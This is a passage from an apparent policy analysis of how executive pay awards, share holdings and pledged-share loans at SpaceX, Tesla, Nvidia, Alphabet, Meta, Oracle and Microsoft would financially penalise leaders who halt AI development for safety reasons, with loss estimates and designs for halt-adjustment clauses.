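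A market-value target can depend on AI without mentioning it. The Mars award has no AI condition, yet it is hard to see how SpaceX could be worth $7.5 trillion without AI. The company estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion a year, including $26.5 trillion from AI. Meta's options also depend on growth that investors now expect mainly from AI. Under such targets, an executive who halts any product could lose money if the halt lowers the share price.

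Ordinary shares have no performance targets, and their owners lose money in proportion to any fall in the price. For founders, these shares are by far the largest financial tie to the company. Leaving out both awards, Musk was due to own about 4.77 billion SpaceX shares after the offering, worth $597 billion at the August 4 price. All the shares in the computing award would be worth $38 billion at that price if he had met every condition. Huang owns roughly 3.5% of Nvidia, or about $185 billion at the $5.3 trillion market value that Fortune reported in April, and his annual pay is tiny by comparison. Pichai and Nadella are hired managers with far smaller stakes, so the terms of their awards matter more to them.

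### How far very large awards have spread

Awards with very high share-price targets predate the AI boom. Tesla and Axon granted them in 2018, and Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase gave them to their founders shortly before listing in 2020 and 2021. They remain unusual. Among the companies in the table, only SpaceX and Meta have awards that pay nothing without a very large rise in the share price or an extraordinary achievement.

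Rivian, an electric-car maker, followed Tesla's example more closely than most companies. In November 2025 its board gave the founder and chief executive, RJ Scaringe, options on up to 36.5 million shares at $15.22 each. They vest as the share price passes levels from $40 to $140 and as Rivian meets targets for operating income and cash flow. The full award could be worth about $4.6 billion. Rivian is developing its own driverless technology, but the award includes no targets for it.

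The award replaced one from 2021, which Rivian cancelled because Scaringe was unlikely to reach its share-price targets. An all-or-nothing award can therefore be less severe in practice, because a board that wants to keep its founder can grant another. Robinhood's founders, by contrast, gave up a large 2021 award in 2023 after the company's shares collapsed.

Meta's plan extends such awards to executives below the chief executive, and Fortune suggested in March that other companies may copy it. If they do, fewer senior people at AI companies could recommend a halt without endangering their own pay.

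## What happens to an award when a programme is stopped

How a halt affects an executive's award can depend on who ordered the halt. Tesla's contract with Musk excuses some missed milestones if the cause lies outside the company, but it has no similar exception for a halt that Musk orders himself.

### Tesla's clause for outside events

The clause applies after a "Covered Event", which is anything "outside of the Company's control" that has a "substantial adverse impact" on Tesla's ability to meet the operational milestone for FSD subscriptions, bots or robotaxis. An event that harms only vehicle deliveries or profit does not trigger it. The contract's non-exhaustive list of examples includes laws, regulations and other government "action or inaction" that restrict the design, sale or operation of these products. It also includes natural disasters, wars, pandemics and similar events that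 impair Tesla's operations.

After such an event, Musk can earn a tranche without the usual number of operational milestones. Tesla must still reach the tranche's market-value milestone, and the test is stricter than usual, because the average over the past year has to meet the target as well as the six-month and 30-day averages. Musk cannot use the clause until September 3, 2028, three years after the grant. (The summary that Tesla sent to shareholders is worded differently and seems to require the event itself to happen after that date. The contract prevails, so an event in 2027 could count.)

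The contract is unclear about which milestones a single event excuses. On a narrow reading, directors would treat only the affected product milestones as met. If an event affected all three product milestones, Musk could earn three tranches at a market value of $3 trillion, worth about $49 billion after the deduction, before Tesla had met any operational milestone. On a broad reading, he could earn any tranche whose market-value milestone Tesla reached, "despite not meeting the required number of Operational Milestones". An order against robotaxis would then excuse the profit milestones too.

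A line in the contract notes that one event may affect several product goals, which favours the narrow reading because the point would hardly matter if any event excused everything. The clause's heading also mentions only product goals, but another term bars anyone from using headings to interpret the contract. Tesla's disinterested directors decide, and their good-faith interpretation is final.

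### A regulator's order, a legal pause and a voluntary halt

If the American road-safety regulator ordered Tesla's driverless cars off the road for a long time, the order would very probably qualify under the clause, which covers government action that restricts the operation of robotaxis. The contract doesn't settle whether an order would qualify if Tesla had brought it on itself, for example by hiding crash reports. Directors might hesitate in that case, because the cause would be partly within the company's control.

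An industry-wide pause imposed by law would also qualify if it seriously delayed one of the three products. A ban on training larger driving models would probably cause such a delay, but a ban on training larger chatbots might not affect Tesla's milestones. If Tesla joined a voluntary pause instead, it would be hard to argue that the pause was outside the company's control. An executive with this contract therefore has a financial reason to prefer a legal pause to a voluntary one.

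A voluntary halt falls outside the clause on any natural reading. Musk could argue that the danger itself was the outside event. That argument might work if a supplier's faulty chip had made the cars unsafe, but it is much less convincing if the flaw was in Tesla's own software.

As a result, Musk could do better by waiting for an order than by stopping first. If a regulator stopped the cars in 2027 and Tesla's market value averaged $2 trillion throughout 2029, he could earn the first tranche around the start of 2030, and the shares would vest in March 2033. If he stopped the cars himself, he would still need to meet an operational milestone, which might not happen until vehicle deliveries reached 20 million in about 2032. The shares would then vest in September 2035. He could ask the regulator for an order, but directors could reasonably doubt that an order Tesla had requested was outside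 its control.

Under the contract, Musk would also be better off selling a dangerous programme than closing it, even though the danger might continue under its new owner. If Tesla sold its robot business, the directors would have to adjust the bot milestone fairly to reflect the lost capacity. If the business was worth more than $20 billion, the market-value milestones Tesla had not yet reached would fall by the full value of the business. Closing the same business would change none of the milestones.

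Musk could also lose his job over a halt. If the board told him to restart a programme and he kept refusing, it might be able to dismiss him for cause, and he would lose his unvested shares. Even a dismissal without cause would end his chance of earning further tranches.

The award has no protection for a voluntary halt, which matters most for the later tranches because the early ones do not depend on any particular product.

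### Adjusted profits and directors' discretion

Many companies already shield executives' pay from certain kinds of bad news by tying it to "adjusted" earnings. These are also called non-GAAP earnings because they depart from GAAP, the standard American accounting rules, by leaving out items that management considers unrepresentative. Brookings' *Decoding CEO pay* cites a large company's 2015 report on its chief executive's $24 million package. The company's pay committee tied 40% of the cash bonus to adjusted earnings per share, 40% to revenue and 20% to new products.

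Adjusted profit measures leave out some one-off costs, usually on the grounds that these show little about how well someone runs a business. Leaving them out can also soften the effect of a halt on an executive's award. Tesla's adjusted EBITDA, for example, excludes impairment, the loss a company records when it writes down an asset. If Tesla closed the Cybercab line and wrote off the machinery, that loss would not count against Musk's profit milestones, but lost fares and any payments to suppliers for cancelled orders would.

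Directors can also change the targets. Tesla's general equity plan for its other employees allows directors to "reduce or waive" the targets on performance shares after granting the shares. Changing Musk's award requires a written agreement between him and the disinterested directors, so the two sides could agree at any time to add protection for a halt. During the pandemic, some boards reset targets that had become unrealistic. In August 2020, for example, General Electric replaced its chief executive's award with one that had lower share-price targets. However, the pandemic was a public event that no executive had chosen, while a safety halt may rest on evidence that only the company has seen.

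Evidence on adjusted earnings gives some reason to worry about how companies would use such protection. Guest, Kothari and Pozen (2023), in *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?*, studied S&P 500 companies, about two-thirds of which announce adjusted earnings. Where these were much higher than GAAP earnings, chief executives received 5% to 20% more than expected, or roughly $600,000 to $2.4 million. Some pay remained unexplained after they controlled for the level of both earnings measures. In an earlier version covering 2010 to 2015, the excess was $2.7 million, or 23%, according to Financial Executives International.

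The companies with large upward adjustments had worse GAAP earnings and share-price performance than others, yet investors, proxy advisers and the media gave them no extra scrutiny. Guest and colleagues could not tell whether boards helped to disguise the high pay or were misled. Their results are correlations, and they found no excess pay at companies that made small adjustments. They also concluded that most chief executive pay probably rewards skill and performance. Even so, a critic of halt protection would fear a similar pattern, in which a company with weak results has a plausible reason to exclude some of them and pays its executives more.

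Garvey and Milbourn (2006) concluded that companies reward executives for good luck but do not penalize them for bad luck. A board that wanted to treat both alike would have to make targets harder after a windfall as well as easier after a halt.

### How a halt adjustment could work

A halt adjustment is a pay term that keeps a safety halt from counting against performance targets. Tesla's contract has no such term for a voluntary halt. It is unknown whether another AI company has adopted one. This comparison covers Tesla's full contract but not the award agreements at SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia, and it did not include a wider search for such terms.

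A workable clause would need a trigger that is hard to invent after the halt. The company could set danger limits for a system in advance, such as a crash rate or a test result showing that a model can help build weapons. The clause would adjust the award only if the system crossed a limit and the company then stopped training it or took it out of use. Some dangers will not fit any limit written beforehand, so a written warning that safety staff gave before the halt might also count as a trigger.

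Someone must then certify that the halt qualifies. The compensation committee is the obvious choice because it already judges performance, but investors may not trust it. Before Tesla's 2025 vote, SHARE, public pension officials and other investors wrote a letter objecting to the board's wide discretion over Musk's milestones (SHARE, 2025). They argued that most directors had close ties to him and that the chair, Robyn Denholm, had received an average of $62 million a year, almost 200 times the average for an S&P 500 director. Directors with that much to lose might find it hard to refuse a chief executive's request. An outside evaluator with access to the system's test results would be more credible, particularly if the chief executive could not dismiss them.

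The clause must also specify what relief the executive gets. Suppose an executive will receive 1 million shares if the company has 1 million driverless cars in service within 60 months. The company adds 20,000 cars a month, so it should reach the target in month 50. After 24 months, with 480,000 cars in service, the executive takes them all off the road for 12 months to fix a safety fault. The cars then return to service, and the company again adds 20,000 a month.

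| Rule | New target or deadline | Result for the executive |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 million cars by month 60 | Loses the tranche, with 960,000 cars at the deadline |
| The clock stops | 1 million cars by month 72 | Earns the tranche in month 62 |
| The target falls in proportion to the time lost | 800,000 cars by month 60 | Earns the tranche in month 52 |
| The target counts as met | None | Earns the tranche in month 25, when the halt begins |

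Without an adjustment, the executive loses the whole tranche after a year's halt, even though the company meets the target only two months late. Stopping the clock delays the award by 12 months instead. Lowering the target leaves the executive almost as well off as without the halt, although the company has 200,000 fewer cars in service than the original target required. If the target counts as met, the executive earns the shares 25 months early and has a reason to halt even a safe programme.

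A limit on how long the deadline can be extended stops the executive from keeping an award open indefinitely. In this example, a six-month limit would allow the deadline to move to month 66, which is enough to save the tranche. For more complicated systems, where a fix could take longer, the company might allow extensions of up to 24 months in total across all halts.

### Calling a failed product a safety halt

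The main objection is that an executive could describe a commercial failure as a safety halt. Suppose demand for the driverless cars runs out at 850,000, too few to meet the target, so in month 45 the executive announces a 12-month halt over a minor fault. If the rule lowers the target to 800,000 cars or counts it as met, the executive earns a tranche that the business's performance did not justify.

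Extending the award's deadline by the length of the halt gives the executive much less to gain. Moving the deadline to month 72 does not create demand for another 150,000 cars, so the executive still earns nothing. Even if the problem were that the fleet was growing too slowly, a real halt would add no working time, because it would use up as many months as it added to the deadline. To profit, the executive would have to keep working during the supposed halt, perhaps by storing new cars for release afterwards, or hope that time alone helped, for example because parts became cheaper. An evaluator should therefore check that work has actually stopped, which is easier to establish than whether a chief executive's motives are sincere.

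An outside evaluator can make mistakes, and a leader who needs its approval before halting might leave a dangerous system running while waiting. The clause could let the leader stop immediately and seek certification within, say, 30 days. If the evaluator refused, the deadline would not change. An honest leader would still face some risk, but the evaluator can be fairly lenient when a leader can gain only extra time. If approval meant immediate payment, the evaluator would have to be much stricter and would reject more genuine halts.

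### Why the share price remains a problem

A halt adjustment changes the conditions for earning shares but does not offset a fall in the share price. If the halt caused the share price in the example to fall from $200 to $140, an executive who earned all 1 million shares would have $140 million in stock instead of $200 million. Any shares the executive already owned would also lose 30% of their value.

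Extending the deadline also does little to help an executive reach a market-value milestone. In the earlier example of a two-year stop at Tesla, adding two years would raise the chance of reaching $2 trillion only from about 65% to 68%. A board could lower the market-value milestone too, but each share the executive earned would still be worth less. For stock options, the board could lower the price the executive pays for the shares, though Tesla's general equity plan requires shareholder approval for this.

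A company could in principle pay the executive cash to make up for the fall. But the executive would then avoid a loss that other shareholders bore, which defeats the purpose of equity pay. For founders, the sums would also be too large to pay. A 10% fall from SpaceX's August 4 price would cost Musk about $60 billion on the shares he already owned.

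## Estimating how much a leader would lose from a halt

The first two premises of the argument describe separate losses, one on shares the leader already owns and one on awards the leader has yet to earn. The estimate adds them:

Loss = Σ (shares owned × price × expected percentage fall) + Σ (shares in an unearned tranche × price if earned × drop in the chance of earning it)

The first sum covers every company in which the leader owns shares. The expected percentage fall is relative to the share price without the halt, so it excludes any fall that would have happened anyway. For a 1% fall, the first sum equals the leader's wealth sensitivity, or delta, which is the dollar change in wealth when the share price changes by 1%.

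The second sum covers every tranche the leader has yet to earn. The price if earned is the share price when the tranche pays out, less anything the holder must pay for the shares. Musk's first Tesla tranche would be worth $7.0 billion to him after that deduction. In the earlier example, a two-year stop lowered his chance of reaching the tranche's market-value milestone from 83% to 65%, so his expected loss on it is 18% of $7.0 billion, or about $1.3 billion. The formula ignores delay, so a tranche that vests in 2035 instead of 2033 adds nothing to the estimated loss, although Musk would rather have it sooner.

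### Share counts and billionaire indexes

American companies publish an ownership table each year in the statement they send shareholders before the annual meeting. It lists the shares that each director and top executive can vote or sell. It also counts options they could exercise within 60 days, which are worth less than shares, and can include restricted stock they may never earn. CBS News' *SpaceX plans biggest stock market debut ever* reported that Musk would have 5.22 billion SpaceX shares with ten votes each. That number probably includes award shares, which he can vote before he earns them. The first sum should use the 4.77 billion shares he owned apart from the awards, so that the awards aren't counted twice.

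Estimates can also go wrong by confusing a leader's share of the votes with his share of the company, which differ when he holds shares that carry extra votes. *SpaceX set for the Moon, Mars and Nasdaq* (Mawson, 2026) puts Musk's stake in SpaceX at 85%, which appears to be a figure for his votes. CBS News gives his share of the votes as 82.4%. His 4.77 billion shares are only about 36% of the company, so using 85% would make his estimated loss more than twice as large as it should be.

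Insider filings are more up to date than ownership tables because directors, top executives and owners of more than 10% of a company must report most trades within two business days. Analysts can easily miss shares in family trusts or count them twice. Executives can also stop filing soon after they leave, unless they own more than 10%.

Bloomberg and Forbes run indexes that estimate each billionaire's total wealth. These help when there is no recent share count, but Bloomberg and Forbes have to guess at private assets and debts. In June, just after SpaceX announced its offering price of $135, Forbes still valued Musk's stake at $542 billion, although his 4.77 billion shares were worth $644 billion at that price. The indexes agree much better now that the shares trade publicly. On November 25, Forbes put his fortune at $816.9 billion and Bloomberg at $813 billion, according to International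 Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026).

Daily changes in a wealth index can also be used to check the first sum. On November 5, Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% and Bloomberg's estimate of Jensen Huang's fortune fell by $15.1 billion to $150.9 billion, according to 凤凰网's *彭博亿万富豪身家一夜缩水1850亿美元，黄仁勋跌出全球前十* (2026). If all $166 billion of his earlier fortune had been in Nvidia stock, the formula would have given a loss of $15.4 billion.

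The same calculation can be reversed to estimate a holding from a reported loss. Burleigh (2026), in *Oracle’s Larry Ellison has fallen from the top 10 richest billionaires*, reported that Ellison, who co-founded the software and cloud company Oracle, lost $10.9 billion on a day when its shares fell about 7.5%. That implies he held about $145 billion of Oracle stock before the fall and $134 billion after it. The estimate may be somewhat high, since his other investments could have fallen that day too.

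### How far might the shares fall?

The percentage falls used here are assumptions. No large AI company is known to have halted for six months on safety grounds, so past price moves can only suggest a plausible range.

For a company that stops alone, 5% is a reasonable low estimate of the loss in value. If a halt delayed all its future profits by six months and changed nothing else, and investors discounted those profits at 10% a year, the company's value would fall by 1 − 1.1^(−0.5), or just under 5%. The company would lose more if customers and researchers left during the halt, and less if much of its business had nothing to do with AI.

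The high figure, 20%, comes from a sudden shock to a single company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that Nvidia lost about $600 billion in value in November 2026 after its board opened an investigation into Huang, its chief executive, and that the shares fell by as much as another 10% when he resigned. Together, the falls came to roughly a fifth of the company's value before the investigation. This is a loose guide, because a leader's departure is very different from a halt and AI shares were already weak.

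An industry-wide slowdown has closer precedents. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made investors doubt that AI would need so many expensive chips. But investors still expected AI to advance quickly.

The sell-off of November 5, 2026 fits better, because it followed midterm elections that made investors fear a slower build-out of data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites a UBS estimate that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American data centre capacity due to be added in 2028. By the close, SpaceX had fallen 9% and Oracle 6.9%. Alphabet and Microsoft, which have large businesses outside AI, were each down only about 2% when Reuters reported during the day. High interest rates and doubts about the return on AI spending also contributed, so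 fear of a slowdown explains only part of the sell-off.

These falls probably understate the cost of an actual slowdown, because investors had learned only that one was more likely. The fall on such news should equal the increase in the probability of a slowdown times the fall if investors were certain of one. If the election raised that probability by 20 percentage points, the fall under certainty would be five times what the market lost that day. The 20 points are a guess, but the result is a high estimate to compare with the observed falls.

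The September calls for slower AI development are less useful as a test. The Nasdaq Composite reached a record high on October 6, according to Reuters, about a month after the heads of the leading AI developers endorsed a slower pace. A record would have been surprising if investors had expected those leaders to slow development soon, though other good news could have outweighed the calls.

### Estimates for six leaders

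EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement* (2026) gives SpaceX's closing price on November 30 as $137.92. At that price, Musk's 4.77 billion SpaceX shares were worth $658 billion. On November 25, when Bloomberg valued his whole fortune at $813 billion, those shares were worth about $640 billion. The remaining amount, roughly $175 billion, was presumably mostly in Tesla stock.

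The table uses Bloomberg's November 12 net worth estimates for Mark Zuckerberg and for Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. International Business Times describes nearly all of Zuckerberg's wealth as Meta stock and Page's as almost entirely Alphabet stock, and treats Brin's as moving with Alphabet too. Satya Nadella isn't rich enough to appear in rankings of the richest people. For him, the table uses an assumed $400 million of Microsoft stock, which is about five years of stock awards at the 2025 rate and includes performance shares he hasn't yet earned.

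| Leader | Shares at stake | Loss per 1% fall | Company stops alone for six months | Whole industry slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $658bn in SpaceX, about $175bn mostly in Tesla | $8.3bn | $33bn to $132bn | $75bn to $375bn |
| Larry Page | $259bn, Alphabet | $2.6bn | $13bn to $52bn | $5bn to $26bn |
| Sergey Brin | $241bn, Alphabet | $2.4bn | $12bn to $48bn | $5bn to $24bn |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $222bn, Meta | $2.2bn | $11bn to $44bn | $4bn to $22bn |
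| Larry Ellison | $134bn, Oracle | $1.3bn | $7bn to $27bn | $9bn to $47bn |
| Satya Nadella | $0.4bn, Microsoft (assumed) | $4m | $20m to $80m | $8m to $40m |

The table is based on an assumed fall of 5% to 20% in a company's shares if it halts alone. For Musk, the assumption is that SpaceX stops developing Grok and Tesla's share price doesn't change. For Oracle, halting means no longer adding computing capacity for AI developers, such as the data centres it has agreed to supply to OpenAI.

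For an industry-wide slowdown, the assumed share-price falls are one to five times those of November 5. That is 9% to 45% for SpaceX and Tesla, 7% to 35% for Oracle, and 2% to 10% for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Assuming that Tesla falls as much as SpaceX seems reasonable, because the resulting low estimate of Musk's loss, $75 billion, is close to the $79.7 billion that 凤凰网 reports he lost on November 5.

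On these assumptions, Page, Brin and Zuckerberg would lose about twice as much from stopping alone as from an industry-wide slowdown, so they have a financial reason to prefer a coordinated pause, apart from any fear of rivals. Musk and Ellison would lose more from the industry-wide slowdown, because their companies sell computing to other AI developers. The contrast depends heavily on the November 5 figures, which reflect fears about data centre construction. Those figures might understate how much a pause in training frontier models would hurt Alphabet, or overstate it if the pause saved the company a lot of spending on new data centres.

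Musk's stock awards could add a lot to his total loss in an industry-wide slowdown. The $1.3 billion expected loss on Tesla's first tranche is small beside the loss on his ordinary shares. But all 12 Tesla tranches would be worth about $818 billion if he earned them, so his expected loss would grow by about $8 billion for each percentage point a slowdown took off his chance of earning them all. Halting Grok alone would have little effect on his SpaceX awards, which depend on data centres in space and a Mars colony. For the other founders in the table, the expected loss on awards is zero or too small to matter.

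The low estimates are within the range of ordinary market movements. 金融界's *美股异动* (2026) reports that SpaceX traded at $131.29 on December 4, which was $6.63 below its close four days earlier. The drop cost Musk about $32 billion, nearly the same as the low estimate for halting Grok for six months. A leader used to such swings might not be frightened by a loss of that size, though a loss the leader chose to cause may feel different from one caused by the market.

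### Jensen Huang's eleven days out of office

Owning shares exposes a person to losses from a halt but doesn't give them the power to order one. Huang was still exposed to those losses when he briefly left Nvidia and gave up that power. He resigned as chief executive and director on November 12, after reports about his personal relationships, including one with a woman whom American intelligence suspected of working for China. Nvidia made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones chair of the board.

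Huang still owned about 3.6% of the company, worth roughly $144 billion at a market value of $4 trillion. Every 1% fall in the shares cost him about $1.4 billion, as it would have while he was in office. If Nvidia had considered stopping sales of a chip for safety reasons that week, Huang would have had much more to lose than Kress, but she and the board would have made the decision. Ranking people by how much money they had at stake would therefore have been a poor way to identify who could order a halt.

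The separation lasted only 11 days. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, after its board heard from senior American officials and concluded that his return posed no national security risk. Less than a week earlier, Jones had told investors that the board did not intend to bring him back. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, in between, Nvidia's shares fell sharply and many people in the industry, including Musk, lobbied for his return. It is hard to know how much each pressure mattered. Still, a board that removed a popular founder for refusing to halt a dangerous programme could face similar pressure to reverse its decision.

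Steve Ballmer ran Microsoft until 2014 and has kept his shares, and Bloomberg now estimates his fortune at $184 billion. A halt at Microsoft could cost him hundreds of times as much as it would cost Satya Nadella, the current chief executive, who would have far more say in the decision. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a level of influence between Ballmer's and Nadella's, because they no longer run Alphabet but sit on its board and hold shares with extra votes.

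### Paper wealth

A founder could not sell a whole stake at the market price. Musk's 4.77 billion SpaceX shares are more than eight times the number SpaceX sold in the largest stock market debut in history. Trying to sell them would push the price down, and he would owe tax on most of the proceeds. If he could keep only 60 cents of each dollar, a halt would cost him 60% of the figure in the table in spendable money, which is still $20 billion at the low end. He can also use the shares without selling them, for example by borrowing against them.

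Whether the loss lasts matters more, because a founder who has no need to sell can wait out a temporary fall. Nvidia had recovered from the DeepSeek sell-off by the summer of 2025. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that AI shares were also recovering from November's falls by December 1. But three days later Oracle fell 9.5% and Nvidia 7.8%, in part because OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. The formula should use only the part of the fall that the founder expects to last. After a unilateral halt, that would be mainly the value of customers and staff who never come back.

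### The cost of a disaster

A halt might also save a leader money by preventing a disaster that would have hurt the company more. Suppose a halt cuts the share price by a fraction *f*, and the disaster would cut it by a fraction *d*. If the halt lowers the chance of the disaster by *p*, the leader comes out ahead only when

*p* × *d* > *f*.

If the halt causes a 10% fall and the disaster would cause an 80% fall, *p* must be more than 12.5 percentage points. The size of the leader's stake does not affect this threshold, because it multiplies both sides.

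This objection is strong when the danger is likely and the company would bear most of the blame. A leader who expected a new driverless system to cause a run of fatal crashes might well save money by stopping it. But if a halt would remove a 2% chance of a catastrophe, that would be worth only 1.6% of the leader's stake, while the halt itself would reduce the stake by 10%. Most people would still find a 2% chance alarming. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, stopping alone may barely lower the chance of the catastrophe, which makes *p* even smaller.

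### Dollars and wellbeing

A dollar means much less to a billionaire than to most people. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, which means that losing a given percentage hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, if Zuckerberg and Nadella held all their wealth in their companies' shares, a 20% fall would hurt them equally, although Zuckerberg would lose $44 billion and Nadella $80 million. The assumption probably still exaggerates the harm to a founder's comfort, since Zuckerberg could buy almost everything with $178 billion that he could with $222 billion.

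Ellison has already lost more than any amount in his row of the table. Bloomberg valued his fortune at $393 billion in September 2025, when Oracle's shares peaked at $345. By November 20, 2026, the shares had fallen to about $102 and his fortune to $139 billion, which Burleigh notes is still thousands of times the threshold for the richest 0.1% of American households. His $254 billion loss was more than five times the high estimate for an industry-wide slowdown, yet he very likely lives just as comfortably as before.

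## Loans secured on shares and the risk of forced sales

A founder who has borrowed against his shares may be unable to wait out a fall in their price, because a large enough fall lets the lender force him to sell. If halting AI development caused such a fall, he could permanently lose shares and votes, even if the price soon recovered.

### How a pledge works

Founders often own a lot of stock but little cash. If they sell shares to raise cash, they owe tax and lose votes. If tax takes a quarter of the proceeds, a founder who wants to spend $3 billion has to sell $4 billion of stock. A founder can instead pledge shares as security for a personal loan, which means paying interest but keeping the votes and any future gains. Fabisik (2019), in *Why do U.S. CEOs pledge their own company's stock?*, studied American chief executives who pledged shares between 2007 and 2016. In 90.5% of cases,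 they wanted cash without giving up stock. The others used the loans to buy more shares or pledged shares as part of a hedge against a fall in the share price.

The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the current value of the pledged shares, so it rises when the share price falls. If it reaches a trigger level in the loan contract, the lender makes a margin call, which is a demand for more security or repayment. A borrower who cannot meet the call faces a forced sale of the pledged shares. If *L* is the loan, *V* the starting value of the pledged shares and *r* the trigger ratio, the price fall that triggers a call is

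1 − *L* / (*r* × *V*).

Suppose a founder borrows $3 billion against $10 billion of stock, and the trigger ratio is 50%. A margin call comes when the shares fall to $6 billion, a drop of 1 − 3 / (0.5 × 10), or 40%. The table shows the result for other loans.

| Loan as a share of starting value | Fall that triggers a call at 50% | Fall that triggers a call at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 86% |
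| 20% | 60% | 71% |
| 30% | 40% | 57% |
| 40% | 20% | 43% |

A unilateral halt that cut the share price by 5% to 20%, the range assumed earlier, would rarely trigger a margin call on a new and cautious loan. Some borrowers have a smaller margin of safety. Fabisik gives a typical trigger of a 28% fall, based on *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock* (Dou, Masulis and Zein, 2019), a study of pledging in Taiwan. That figure assumes a loan of 60% of the shares' value and a lender that requires security worth at least 120% of the loan.

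### Pledges by Ellison, Musk and Son

Larry Ellison borrowed billions for the purchase of the media company Warner Bros. instead of selling Oracle shares, according to Dobler (2026), in *Ellison verschuldet sich für Warner, statt Oracle-Aktien zu verkaufen*. In September 2026, the German market report *Verpfändung* (2026) put his latest pledge at 67 million additional Oracle shares. Those shares were worth about $6.8 billion at the November 20 price of $102. Ehsan (2026), in *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock*, reported that he had also pledged Tesla and SpaceX shares for loans tied to the Warner deal. An industry-wide slowdown would probably lower the value of all three holdings at once.

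The extra Oracle shares might secure new borrowing or add collateral to older loans. By November 20 Oracle's share price was 70% below its September 2025 peak. After a fall that large, a loan that began at 15% of the shares' value would equal 50% of their value, enough for a margin call if the trigger ratio were 50%. According to Oninvest, Oracle's filings usually include an assurance from the board that Ellison can repay his loans without using the pledged shares.

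Elon Musk had 207,498,721 Tesla shares "eligible to be pledged" for personal loans at the end of 2025, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*. These were half of the 413 million shares he held through his trust and were worth about $80 billion at the October 21 price. Tesla limits his borrowing to $3.5 billion or 25% of the value of the pledged shares, whichever is lower. If he pledged all the eligible shares and borrowed $3.5 billion, the price would have to fall 91% before the loan reached a trigger of 50% of the shares' value. Tesla's directors and executives had borrowed less than 1% of the value of their pledged shares.

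Musk can exceed the limit to pay the tax on his 2018 and 2025 awards, or the deduction due when the 2025 award vests. For the first tranche alone, that deduction is more than three times the normal limit.

Other Tesla directors and executives can borrow up to 15% of the value of the shares they pledge. Tesla gives the example of a director who has borrowed $240,000 against 1,000 shares priced at $1,600. If the price falls to $1,200, the director must repay $60,000. The policy makes a forced sale by a lender less likely, but anyone who borrows up to the limit needs cash to repay part of the loan after even a small fall in the share price.

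It is unclear how many of his SpaceX shares Musk has pledged, if any. Most of them carry ten votes each, so he could lose far more votes in a forced sale of SpaceX shares than in a forced sale of Tesla shares.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, had pledged about 154.2 million SoftBank shares as collateral by December 2025. The Straits Times' *SoftBank's CEO trims share pledges by $2.7b after AI rally* (2025) reports that he had reduced the pledged total by 19.4 million shares in the preceding months, to 31% of his holding. The proportion was nearly 39% in March 2020.

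Son does not run a leading AI developer, but SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI. SoftBank has borrowed $10 billion against that stake, according to Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026), and it bought part of the stake with an earlier loan from many of the same lenders. A halt at OpenAI could therefore weaken the security for SoftBank's loan. It could also lower SoftBank's share price, which would weaken the security for Son's personal loans.

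### How a pledge changes the decision to halt

In the example above, suppose the share price had already fallen 30% when the founder learned of a danger, leaving the pledged shares worth $7 billion. If a halt then caused a further fall of 14%, the shares would be worth $6 billion against a loan of $3 billion, which would trigger a margin call.

Suppose the lender wants the loan-to-value ratio back at 30%. The founder could repay $1.2 billion in cash or pledge another $4 billion of stock. If he could do neither, he would have to sell $1.7 billion of the pledged shares and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan. If he had to pay a quarter of the proceeds in tax, he would have to sell $2.7 billion, or 44% of the pledged shares.

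If the share price then returned to its pre-halt level, an owner with no loan would have lost nothing. The founder who had pledged shares would have received $2.7 billion for shares now worth $3.1 billion, paid about $670 million in tax, and permanently lost the votes attached to those shares. A founder who values control may care more about the votes than the money.

Dou and colleagues describe a spiral in which lenders sell pledged shares as the price falls, which lowers the price further and triggers more margin calls. A founder with large pledges might fear that a halt would start such a spiral, and would have most reason to fear it when the share price was already low.

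However, a pledge can favour a halt. If the share price fell 10% after a halt and 80% after a disaster, as in the earlier example, the founder with a new loan and a 40% trigger would face a margin call only after the disaster. The loan would then increase his losses from the disaster but not from the halt. If the loan is non-recourse, the lender can take only the pledged shares, so the founder's losses on those shares stop growing once they are worth less than the debt.

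### What borrowers did when prices fell

Bernard Ebbers, who ran the telecommunications company WorldCom, borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars against his shares. When the price fell, WorldCom lent him money and guaranteed his debts so that he could meet margin calls without selling. He was later tried over an accounting fraud that had propped up the share price. Prosecutors argued that his debts gave him a motive, and the jury convicted him. Dou and colleagues include WorldCom in their list of scandals related to pledging. The case supports the worry that a borrower will avoid releasing bad news, though executives without such loans commit fraud too. American law has barred companies from lending to their executives since 2002, so a chief executive today could not get the same rescue.

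Aubrey McClendon, co-founder and chief executive of the gas producer Chesapeake Energy, sold $569 million of shares in 2008 to cover margin calls. Dou and colleagues associate the sale with a 40% drop in the share price, although some of that drop must have come first and caused the calls. McClendon lost nearly all his shares but remained chief executive until 2013. His case is weak evidence of whether he would have avoided a decision that would lower the share price in order to protect his holding, because the price fell as a result of the financial crisis and not a choice he made.

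Many borrowers avoid a forced sale. During the market crash of early 2020, the family of the Indian industrialist Gautam Adani pledged another $1.4 billion of stock, and the Hinduja family repaid debt, according to the Buenos Aires Times. But in 2018, when a stock index on China's Shenzhen exchange fell 40%, brokers sold pledged shares in at least 36 companies.

### Studies of risk and company value

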